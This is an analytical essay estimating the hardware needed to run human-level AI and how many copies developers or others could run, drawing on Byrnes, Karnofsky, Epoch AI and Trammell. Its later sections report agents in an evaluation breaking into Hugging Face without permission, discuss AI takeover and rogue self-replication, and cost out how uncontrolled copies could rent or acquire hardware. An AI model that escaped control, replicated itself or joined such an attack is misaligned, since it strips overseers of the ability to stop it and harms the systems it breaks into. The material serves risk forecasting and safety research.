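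The development of language models partly supports both Cannell and Byrnes. Mixture-of-experts models use a lot of memory to reduce the arithmetic per token, which is the kind of tradeoff Cannell describes. But small models have reached abilities that once required models many times their size, so the first system with a given ability is a poor guide to how much memory that ability needs. Byrnes allows for a few years of such improvement.

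Cannell estimates that an AGI would need about 1,000 graphics processors, mainly for their memory. Such a cluster could run about 1,000 copies at once, because they would share one set of weights. If he is right, a gaming computer couldn't run even one copy, but a company running all 1,000 in a data centre would pay for only about one processor per copy.

### Much lower and much higher estimates

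Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, has suggested that far less hardware could be enough. He said a superintelligence could "probably" run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, although he added that he didn't know. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human researchers could eventually get AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, but he thought it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

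Byrnes knows of no written argument for these claims. A 286 can use at most 16 MB of memory, and he doubts that anyone could fit enough knowledge about the world into that. His own estimate of 10 GB is more than 600 times larger. A home computer from 1995 usually had no more than 16 MB of memory, though it also had a hard disk.

Vision is another problem for a 286, though it is easier to get around than the memory problem. Suppose the computer has to catch a ball using black-and-white images of 320 by 240 pixels. If it does nine multiplications and nine additions for each pixel, it needs about 1.1 seconds per image, and the ball has landed by the time it has processed three. A cleverer program could look at only one pixel in 16 and then concentrate on the area around the ball, which would take less than a tenth of a second per image. Neither problem has much bearing on what people could build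 in the next few decades, because Yudkowsky's claim is about the limits of software after centuries of work.

At the other extreme, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the computing power that an AI matching humans would need five years after its first demonstration. About 3,600 RTX 4090s would supply that much. Byrnes thinks the estimate is at least 3,000 times too high. He suspects that some forecasters assumed AI would improve only by getting bigger. He adds that the question sets a much lower standard than his own, so a huge and inefficient language model might meet it before anyone discovers a better method.

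A computer must use at least a certain amount of energy to erase a bit, and one forecaster expected evolution to have brought the brain within about a hundredfold of that limit. Since the brain runs on 20 watts, this would imply an enormous amount of computation. Byrnes replies that the brain uses much of its energy for things other than computation, such as moving signals along nerve fibres.

### What a current model adds

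Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model with a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token. If it writes 50 tokens per second, its arithmetic comes to:

- 2 × 32 billion × 50 = 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is lower than every estimate in the table and about a thirtieth of Byrnes's upper bound, though it is higher than the lowest figure Carlsmith derives from Moravec's work on the retina and higher than Byrnes's figure after his hundredfold discount. An RTX 4090 could do this much arithmetic at 4% of its advertised speed. But K2.6's weights take up 500 to 590 GB, so at least 21 of these cards would be needed to hold them.

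K2.6 can write programs and answer difficult questions, so at least some skilled work takes less arithmetic than these estimates give for a whole brain. K2.6 is too large to fit in a gaming card's memory, and most brain-based estimates leave out memory requirements.

It doesn't follow that 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s is enough for human-level intelligence. K2.6 can't do science like von Neumann, and its FLOP count doesn't show whether the reason is too little computation, the wrong design or inadequate training. The brain also controls a body and interprets what the eyes see. The comparison also depends on speed. Someone speaking at 150 words per minute produces about 3.5 tokens per second, and at that rate K2.6 would need only 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, but nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to a second of human thought.

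The brain also keeps learning, while K2.6's weights stay fixed as it works. Byrnes considers continuous learning essential for AGI. If K2.6 updated its weights after every token, the arithmetic would only triple, to about 10¹³ FLOP/s. But the standard training method needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 TB for K2.6, which would fill the memory of more than 600 RTX 4090s. An AGI that learns as it works could fit on a gaming computer only if it had far fewer parameters or a way of learning that needs much less memory.

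Human-level intelligence may not need the hundreds of gigabytes that K2.6 takes up, because the model probably stores far more facts than any person knows. Much of its memory may hold facts that a scientist would look up.

### A small-hardware route to powerful AI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that a new kind of AI, far more powerful than today's language models and needing much less computation, will appear suddenly. He doesn't expect today's models to develop into it. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't discovered yet, and he offers the human brain as proof that it exists.

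He expects progress to be very fast once someone finds it. He guesses that after the new kind of AI first does something impressive, making it better than humans in essentially every field will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* estimates that this will take millions of person-years.

In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader replied that a simple core could still take a long time to turn into working algorithms. This seems right, because an idea that is easy to describe once known can be very hard to find. The brain shows that an efficient method exists, but not how close researchers are to finding one. Another reader made a similar point about neuroscience, an old field that still hasn't found the brain's basic algorithm, if there is one.

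There is also disagreement about whether the secret of the brain's efficiency is still undiscovered. *Foom & Doom 1* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If he is right, there may be no great leap in efficiency left to find, and hardware needs would continue to fall gradually as developers improve existing models.

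Another reply gives about a 3% chance to the most extreme version of the scenario, in which a team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's 75% is for running an AGI after years of refinement, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A system could eventually run on a gaming computer even if a large company needed a data centre to develop it.

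### Learning and working in humans and in AI

If an engineer is ready to start work at 20, and the brain does about the same amount of computation every year, then raising the engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes contrasts this with a claim by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training an AI could take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year, a ratio more than ten million times higher. Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated from the computation used to train language models.

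Existing models fall between the two. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second nonstop produces about 1.6 billion tokens per year. At that rate, one copy of GPT-3 would take about 570 years to do as much arithmetic as its training required, and one copy of Llama 3 8B would take about 28,000 years. The ratio would be higher if a year of human work equaled fewer tokens.

On a podcast, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, attributed the difference to the shortness of human life. A model as large as the brain would ideally learn from far more data than a person encounters. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with one parameter for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A person taking in the equivalent of ten tokens per second would need about six million years to reach that total. People would have died of other causes long before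 then, so the brain evolved to learn from much less data.

Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is most of the explanation. He believes the brain's useful capacity is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests. His own explanation is that different algorithms have different ratios, and he thinks the cortex learns so differently from a transformer that Chinchilla's ratio probably doesn't apply to it.

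The figure of 20 also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Moravec notes that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, or less than a gigabyte, so it can't specify the strengths of 100 trillion synapses. Most of what an engineer knows must be learned after birth. But a small amount of inherited information can be very valuable if it makes that learning efficient, and researchers might need a great deal of computation to find an equally good design.

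At Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20 years of learning comes to 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it comes to slightly more than DeepMind used for Chinchilla. If AI could learn as efficiently as a person and Byrnes is right about the hardware needed to run it, people could both train and run an AGI on gaming computers. A single graphics card learning at human speed would still need 20 years. Finishing in a month would take about 240 cards at full efficiency and a way to divide the learning among them.

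## Copies run on the developer's own computers after training

A company that has just trained a model still has the computers it used, and they can run many copies of the model. Several scenarios in which advanced AI quickly transforms the world, or takes it over, start from this fact. Holden Karnofsky argued in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them.

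Karnofsky took his costs from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI that can do roughly the same intellectual work as a person. For a system that arrives around 2036, he assumed:

- training: 10³⁰ FLOP
- running: 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each copy
- running time for the same computation: 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

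The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with 5–10% of the world's working-age population, or more than 1,000 times the staff of Google. He expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to run on less computation. He also notes that the number would be even larger under the report's central estimates, which have such a system arriving later.

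The number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the computers are, and therefore on how long training took. Karnofsky's figure is the number running at once if training took a year. A company that did the same training in 60 days would need computers six times as fast, which could run 1.9 billion copies at once.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects what his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he predicts that the computers used to train such a model could run millions of copies of it, based on the size of the clusters that companies should have by about 2027. Each copy could work on its own task, though the physical world and other software might slow it down. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI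 by the end of 2027, once it has made its algorithms much more efficient.

| Scenario | Copies at once | Speed of each copy | Computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | several hundred million | human | all those used for training, if it took a year |
| Amodei | millions | 10 to 100 times human | all those used for training |
| AI 2027 | about 1 million | 50 times human | 6% of the company's computing |

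Each copy in AI 2027 runs at 500 words, or about 700 tokens, per second. Together the copies produce as much text as 14 million copies would at 50 tokens per second, so the number of copies is of little use without their speed.

### A check that needs no model size

Outsiders rarely know how many parameters a leading model has, but they don't need to know this to estimate the number of copies. Training takes 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If training lasts T seconds, the computers do 6ND ÷ T FLOP per second. A copy that writes s tokens per second needs 2Ns. Dividing one by the other removes N:

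- copies = 3D ÷ (T × s)

For example, suppose a company trains a model for 60 days on 15 trillion tokens, the number Meta used for Llama 3. Its computers process about 2.9 million tokens per second in training and could process three times as many when running the model. At 50 tokens per second for each copy, they could run about 170,000 copies at once.

| Training tokens | Training time | Tokens per second per copy | Copies |
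|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 60 days | 50 | 170,000 |
| 15 trillion | 120 days | 50 | 87,000 |
| 15 trillion | 60 days | 10 | 870,000 |
| 15 trillion | 60 days | 700 | 12,000 |
| 100 trillion | 60 days | 50 | 1.2 million |

Slower training means fewer copies, because a company that takes twice as long over the same job has half as many computers.

*Counting AGIs* also quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could have run 300,000 copies of it at 10 words per second. The formula gives the same number if OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 11 trillion tokens in 90 days. OpenAI has published neither figure, but both are plausible.

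Reaching Amodei's numbers would require more training data or a shorter training run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses an estimate that people think at about 380 words per minute, or about eight tokens per second. To run a million copies at ten times that speed, a company that trains for 60 days would need about 144 trillion tokens of training data, nearly ten times as many as Meta used. At a hundred times human speed, it would need 1,440 trillion.

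Karnofsky's numbers are much further from current practice. If a copy writes eight tokens per second, his 300 million years of running time implies training on about 28,000 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 times Meta's total. Most of those tokens would presumably have to come from reinforcement learning or other data that the model generates itself. If the developer instead followed Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would produce a much larger model that takes more computation to run, and the same amount of computation could run about 21 million copies for a year. That is a fifteenth of Karnofsky's figure, but ten times the number of people at the world's largest employer.

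### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that chips work as efficiently when generating text as they do in training. In practice, chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they reach 30% of their top speed in training and 10% when running the model, the 170,000 copies become 58,000. With the figures that Sardana and colleagues assumed, 50% and 1%, the number falls to about 3,500. Lower-precision arithmetic increases the number of copies, because developers often train at 16 bits and run the finished model at 4 bits, which recent chips process about four times as fast.

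Long texts reduce the number much further, as an estimate for Kimi K2.6 shows. Training a model with its 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About ten of Nvidia's GB200 racks could do this in 60 days, if they ran at 30% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's estimates of how much text such racks produce with K2.6 then give the number of copies those ten racks could run at 50 tokens per second:

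| Prompt length (tokens) | Copies on ten racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 84,000 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 128,000 | 2,000 |

The figure in the last row is too low for agents that reuse their KV caches, because ten racks can hold the caches of about 29,000 conversations of that length. But the chips would have to read all those caches for every new token, so each copy would write fewer than 50 tokens per second. So for a model of this kind, the formula's result is about two times too high for short jobs and may be tens of times too high for long ones.

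The formula gives too low a number if it includes the time spent on reinforcement learning but not the computation. Suppose that a developer trains a model on text for 60 days, then uses the same computers for 60 days of reinforcement learning. Those computers could run 170,000 copies, but using all 120 days with only the computation for text gives 87,000. The calculation has to include both the time and the computation for reinforcement learning, or neither.

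The formula's estimate can also be too low because a company has far more computers than a final training run uses, including those that serve customers. If the company moved all of them to a new model, it could run many times more copies than the formula gives.

### How many workers OpenAI could run

In the Epoch AI article on digital workers, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated the size of that larger fleet. They started from press reports suggesting that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips, and assigned 44% of it to running models. They assumed that the chips reach 5% to 30% of their top speed and that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. That gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day.

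They also estimated the total from ChatGPT usage. About 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens, and other software that uses OpenAI's models adds a quarter as much, for a total of 20 trillion a day. Their combined estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million per second. At 50 tokens per second for each copy, that would be about 4.4 million copies, 25 times as many as the formula gives for a 60-day training run on 15 trillion tokens.

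Converting tokens into workers is harder. Epoch AI gives two methods:

- A person who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens equal the work of about 80 million people.
- GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of such work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens. That gives 2.4 to 24 million people.

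Epoch AI combined these estimates into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The second method is more convincing because it compares tokens with finished work, but it covers only software tasks. Epoch AI stresses that the estimate applies only to tasks the models can already do.

A comparison based on the brain gives a much lower number. If a human mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, OpenAI's computers could run only about 100,000 minds. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but by these figures it is about 70 times smaller.) At the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s Karnofsky assumed, the same computers could run about a million. Estimates of how many digital workers a company could deploy therefore depend as much on the definition of a worker as on the number of chips.

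By Epoch AI's conversions, 170,000 copies running day and night at 50 tokens per second would do the work of 94,000 to 3.1 million people, which is closer to the workforce of a very large company than to that of a large country.

Companies have said little about how many copies they run for their own work. Anthropic reportedly stated in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents had run at once on one of its internal platforms. The company's total could be much higher, since the figure covers only that platform. The figure also doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did.

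For the whole world, the numbers are already closer to Karnofsky's. Li and Bye used their forecast of AI chip production from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many agents, or continuously running sessions of a model, those chips could run. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a more efficient open-weight model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. But the chips will belong to many companies, and delays in building data centres could leave some unused beyond 2027.

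### The first capable systems may be expensive to run

All these estimates assume that one copy can do one worker's job. This may not be true of the first systems that can do a difficult job. At its high setting, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. If the first AI that can do a scientist's work needs as much repetition, 170,000 copies will do the work of only about 170 scientists.

The usual reply is that the cost soon falls. Epoch AI reports that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026. If both trends continued, OpenAI could buy about 40 times as much work of a fixed quality each year as the year before, enough to offset a thousandfold higher cost in about two years. Using growth in computing power instead of spending would count cheaper chips twice, because the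 price already reflects them. The benchmarks cover maths, science and games, so the price of real work may fall more slowly.

This reply supports the claim that a huge number of copies will eventually exist, but not that they will exist as soon as training ends. A two-year delay would matter a great deal in a scenario where the AI improves itself within months, because it would give governments and other companies time to see what the system can do while only a few copies exist.

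Epoch AI estimates that, for tasks GPT-5 can do, it could do an hour of a programmer's work for $1 to $10, while the programmer would cost $50 to $100. An AI that needed ten times as many tokens could still compete on price for some of this work, but one that needed a thousand times as many could not.

### Customers want the same chips

A developer that wants to run a million copies for its own purposes has to take the chips from other uses. Demand for tokens is already outgrowing supply, so the developer may have to turn away paying customers, whose money it needs to buy more chips.

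Li and Bye's forecast allows a rough estimate of the sales a company would lose by keeping agents for its own research. They calculate that AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices. Divided among a fifth of the 33 to 171 million agents they forecast, that revenue comes to about $9 to $92 for each hour an agent runs. A company that kept a million agents would lose at least $76 billion a year in sales, more than OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. The real loss would probably be smaller, because prices would fall if that many agents were for sale. Li and Bye are also unsure whether demand will grow fast enough to use them all.

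Competition for chips is a weaker objection to AI 2027, where the copies use only 6% of the company's computing. Companies already reserve much more than that for research and development, and a company that expected its AI to do better research could run copies in place of some experiments. But AI researchers need chips for experiments as much as human researchers do, which limits how many experiments the company could replace.

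The developer could also run more copies by waiting until it has more chips. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Because new chips also do more computation per watt, Epoch AI expects the leading companies' computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026. If growth continued at that rate, a company that could run 170,000 copies of a model today could run about 2.7 million copies of the same model in two years.

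Renting chips would be quicker, as Karnofsky suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so in principle they could have rented much more. But the chips' owners have their own uses for them, and some are direct competitors. If a company were known to have a human-level AI, its rivals, and probably its government, would also take an interest in what it was renting.

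### Whether copies add up

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions forecasts in which millions of AI researchers cause explosive progress. Although two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, two research teams that do the same work make no more discoveries than one, because a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing.

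Standard growth models allow for diminishing returns to research, so doubling the number of researchers may produce much less than double the rate of progress. But the models put no limit on how fast progress can get if the number of researchers keeps rising. Trammell thinks there must be a limit at any given time. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it has, because they need to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Many AI experiments also consist of steps that have to happen in order. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment faster.

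If, for example, progress grows with the number of researchers to the power of 0.7, doubling the number makes progress 1.6 times as fast. 170,000 copies then achieve only as much as 4,600 would if their work added up perfectly. Making every researcher twice as fast, however, doubles the pace of their work. Under these assumptions, a million copies at 50 times human speed would achieve more than three times as much as 50 million at human speed. The speeds in Amodei's and AI 2027's scenarios may therefore matter more than the number of copies, as long as the AIs don't spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

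Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If three people each independently get a question wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Trammell thinks today's models have much less variety of thought than a human team of the same size, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

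He doesn't measure this, but o1's results on the AIME maths exam offer some evidence. The most common of 64 answers was wrong on 17% of the problems, and asking more copies would mostly have confirmed the wrong answer. When a separate program chose among 1,000 answers, its choice was wrong on only 7% of the problems, so some attempts had been right on many of the problems where the most common answer was wrong. Extra copies are much more useful when there is a reliable way to check their work.

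AI systems doing research would also have some advantages over human researchers. New copies can start with everything an existing one knows, and they can share code and records of experiments without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that far more copies than humans could work together productively. Developers could also fine-tune copies to differ from one another, and eventually get more variety than a human team has. He cites Anthropic's existing system for coordinating teams of agents as an example of technology that lets one project use more computing at once.

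The effect on progress depends on how quickly such technology improves. Trammell concludes that if it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts of an explosion hold. If it improves more slowly, but still fast enough, the explosion comes later. In the worst case, progress speeds up and then stays at the faster rate. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find out when extra agents start repeating each other's work. The question has hardly been studied, so forecasts that assume millions of AI researchers currently depend on a guess about how well they work together.

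Similarity could help the copies if they attempted a takeover. In Karnofsky's scenario, they need to agree on a goal and trust one another, which may be easier for copies with the same weights than for human conspirators. But the copies would also share weaknesses, so a method that detected or stopped one would probably work on the rest.

### Which conclusions need large numbers

Karnofsky presents two ways in which AI could defeat humanity, and the number of copies matters much more in the second. In the first, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI far cleverer than people hacks their computers, manipulates them and invents new weapons. A few thousand copies of such an AI might be plenty. Karnofsky's own argument is about AI with only human ability, for which he writes that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". With 170,000 copies instead of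 several hundred million, there would be too few to rival the world's population on the day training ends. There could still be enough later, once many companies are running AI on hardware all over the world.

The number of copies matters less to AI 2027's forecast of faster AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total. If the forecast of a million copies were ten times too high, the company would still have 100,000 AI researchers, or ten for each of those employees, and each would think 50 times as fast as a person. The forecast would be much less likely to hold if the AIs were worse than people at choosing experiments, or if experiments took weeks however fast the researchers thought.

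AI's effect on the wider economy depends on both the ability and the number of copies. When work can be divided into separate tasks, such as answering different customers' questions or working on separate pieces of code, twice as many copies do about twice as much. But the 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's analysis would be too few for explosive economic growth even if they could fully replace people, because the world has hundreds of times as many human workers.

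Models' ability still limits their use in ordinary office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Running more copies of these models wouldn't change that result unless something could separate their good work from the bad. But the chips to run millions of copies are already in place, so a company whose next model met the standard could run many copies of it as soon as it switched those chips from the old model.

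## Copies run outside the developer's control

A company can switch off copies of a model that run on its own computers, but not copies on other people's machines. Once someone has downloaded Kimi K2.6, its developer, Moonshot AI, has no control over what they do with it. People control nearly all such copies today. Some researchers worry about rogue replication, also called autonomous replication, in which an AI keeps itself running, acquires more hardware and multiplies with nobody in charge. Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the threat gets too little discussion, and called for a non-proliferation treaty.

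However skilled such an AI became, each copy would still need memory, bandwidth and electricity.

### Whose computers the agents use

An AI agent consists of a model, which needs powerful hardware, and a much smaller program that lets the model use other software. The two can run on different machines. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, points out that an agent running its own weights needs substantial computing power, while one that uses a hosted model over the internet needs only a laptop. An agent that uses a hosted model stops working if the host cuts off its access, wherever the smaller program is running.

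In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI was running the evaluation, so it supplied the computing power. The incident shows that many agents can act together without permission, but not that they could have kept running on their own hardware.

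*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates such incidents into breaking out of a restricted environment and breaking into someone else's system. Both had happened by October 2026, but Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical. A report by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a similar distinction. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, Hayum calls the agents in the summer's incidents "persistent" and reserves "sovereign" for agents that could obtain their own computing resources, replicate across networks and resist being shut down.

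A group of agents could also run without permission on the developer's own computers, where the hardware is already in place. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected the level of robustness agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. The assessment wasn't fully independent of the companies, which could withdraw without METR saying so and could remove non-public information from the report.

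### What tests of self-replication measure

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divides autonomous replication into four abilities: getting a model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. It tests these abilities with 20 evaluations in a closed environment, often using simulated versions of outside services.

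In the first round, the Institute tested seven leading models. On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That number fell to nine when the model faced the hardest versions. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that on 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

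The Institute warns that these are simplified versions of real tasks, and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would need to complete several steps in order without being noticed. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and any failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But many copies could each make an attempt, so a low success rate is less reassuring than it would be for a single intruder.

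A model that fails some of the essential tasks in RepliBench probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all separately might still be unable to combine them. The scores also don't show how many copies an AI could afford to run, which depends on the model's size.

### Renting servers for Kimi K2.6

Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough for the 590 GB version of Kimi K2.6 with up to 50 GB left for the KV caches. At the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumes, they cost $16 an hour. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, uses a price of $4 per chip-hour for the older A100, which can have as much memory as the H100. Eight A100s would then cost $32 an hour. Both prices are accounting assumptions rather than market quotes. At these prices, one server costs about $140,000 to $280,000 a year.

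The first copy has to pay for the whole server, because the weights take up almost all of its memory. Further copies need only their own caches, at about 35 KB per token of text. With Epoch AI's adjustments for the speed of real hardware, an H100 server could run roughly this many copies:

| Text held by each copy | Copies per server | Tokens per second, each copy | Rent per copy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
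| 10,000 tokens | 140 | 12 | $0.11 to $0.23 |
| 128,000 tokens | 11 | 35 | $1.45 to $2.91 |

These numbers are on the high side, because other software also needs some memory and the speeds leave out the time spent reading prompts. An agent working on a long task would be closer to the second row. A yearly budget then pays for the following numbers of copies, running day and night:

| Yearly budget | Servers | Copies with 128,000 tokens | Copies with 10,000 tokens |
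|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3 to 7 | 33 to 77 | 420 to 980 |
| $100 million | 356 to 713 | 3,900 to 7,800 | 50,000 to 100,000 |

If K2.6 needs as many tokens for a programmer's day of work as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, 7,800 copies each writing 35 tokens per second could do the work of about 3,000 to 30,000 programmers. That would be the workforce of a large organisation, but far fewer than the 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI.

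Running even one copy of a larger model costs more. Kimi K3 needs at least 1,400 GB for its weights, which would take three of these servers, at $48 to $96 an hour. A model with 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits would need eight servers, which would cost $1.1 to $2.2 million a year. A group with little money could therefore be unable to run its most capable model at all, even if each additional copy were cheap.

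To pay for itself, a copy with a long text would have to earn more than its rent of $1.45 to $2.91 an hour. It couldn't do this just by selling text, because the output of eleven such copies would bring in about $5.50 an hour at Moonshot AI's price, compared with $16 to $32 in rent, though Moonshot AI also charges for prompts. With 140 short texts, the output would be worth about $24 an hour. The copies would need to find work that pays more than selling text at a normal provider's price. An hour of programming at human rates would more than cover a copy's hourly rent, but the copy would have to win the work and complete it reliably.

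If copies earned more than they cost, the population could grow until it ran out of paying work or available hardware. The Rogue Replication Timeline, a variation on *AI 2027*, describes a scenario with about 100,000 uncontrolled instances by November 2026 and about a million after a more capable model leaks in early 2027. Running 100,000 copies of K2.6 would take about 73,000 H100s and $1.3 to $2.5 billion a year with long texts, or about 5,700 H100s and $100 to $200 million a year with short texts. Sourbut still called full escape hypothetical in October 2026, so the scenario's dates appear to have been too early.

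The world has enough chips for populations of this size. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) estimates that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors over four years, based on about $472 billion of revenue and prices of roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million, and some of the revenue came from networking equipment and other products. 73,000 chips would be about 0.6% of even the lower figure. But existing owners use most of these chips or rent them out, so an uncontrolled population that rented chips would have to compete with other customers for them.

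The eight H100s in a server would alone cost $200,000 to $320,000 to buy. A $10,000 workstation with 512 GB of memory could run a version of K2.6 with its experts reduced to 3 bits. Spread over four years, the workstation's price comes to about 29 cents an hour plus electricity, so one copy on it would cost less per hour than a long-text copy on a rented server. But it would be slow, especially at reading long prompts, and the buyer would have to pay the full price upfront.

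### Models that fit on home computers

A much smaller model can run on far more machines. Qwen3.8 27B fits on a gaming card like the RTX 4090 or 5090. If an RTX 5090 costs $2,500, lasts four years and draws 500 watts, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a copy on it costs about 15 cents an hour. That is roughly a tenth of the cost of the cheapest K2.6 copy working with long texts on a rented server, although the gaming card couldn't hold as long a text.

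An RTX 5090 has about 15 GB left for the KV cache once the weights and other software are loaded. Epoch AI allows 0.87 MB per token for models of this size, so the card can hold about 18,000 tokens, while an RTX 4090 can hold about 8,000. Some models have smaller caches, but an agent on a gaming card may still have to discard or summarise much of its earlier work.

The total number of capable gaming cards is uncertain because Nvidia doesn't publish sales figures for each model. A million RTX 5090s running Qwen3.8 27B could produce at most about 120 million tokens per second, more than half of Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for all of OpenAI's models. But they would be running a much weaker model, and owners switch many gaming computers off or use them for other things.

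Most of Nvidia's data-centre chips also have enough memory to run such a model, which puts the number of capable chips at around ten million or more, not counting gaming cards. An ordinary PC with 32 GB of main memory could hold the model too, and could generate up to seven tokens per second if its memory delivers 100 GB per second.

Anthropic tested still cheaper hardware in October 2026, running Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026). The boxes cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter. At that speed, a 500-word answer takes about half an hour. A software task that takes a person an hour would take the boxes 3 to 30 days if it needed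 as many tokens as GPT-5 uses.

The 15 boxes cost about $825 in total, a third of the price of an RTX 5090, but that card could generate text up to 300 times as fast when running Qwen3.8 27B. Matching the card's total output would take about 4,600 boxes, at a cost of $250,000. Very cheap devices can run a model without a data centre, but they are a poor way to get much work out of it.

Anthropic also tested whether models could copy themselves. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. In another test, Anthropic set up eight simulated devices that it had deliberately made easy to access. The much larger GLM-5.2 installed a small model on all eight in four out of five trials, and on seven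 in the other.

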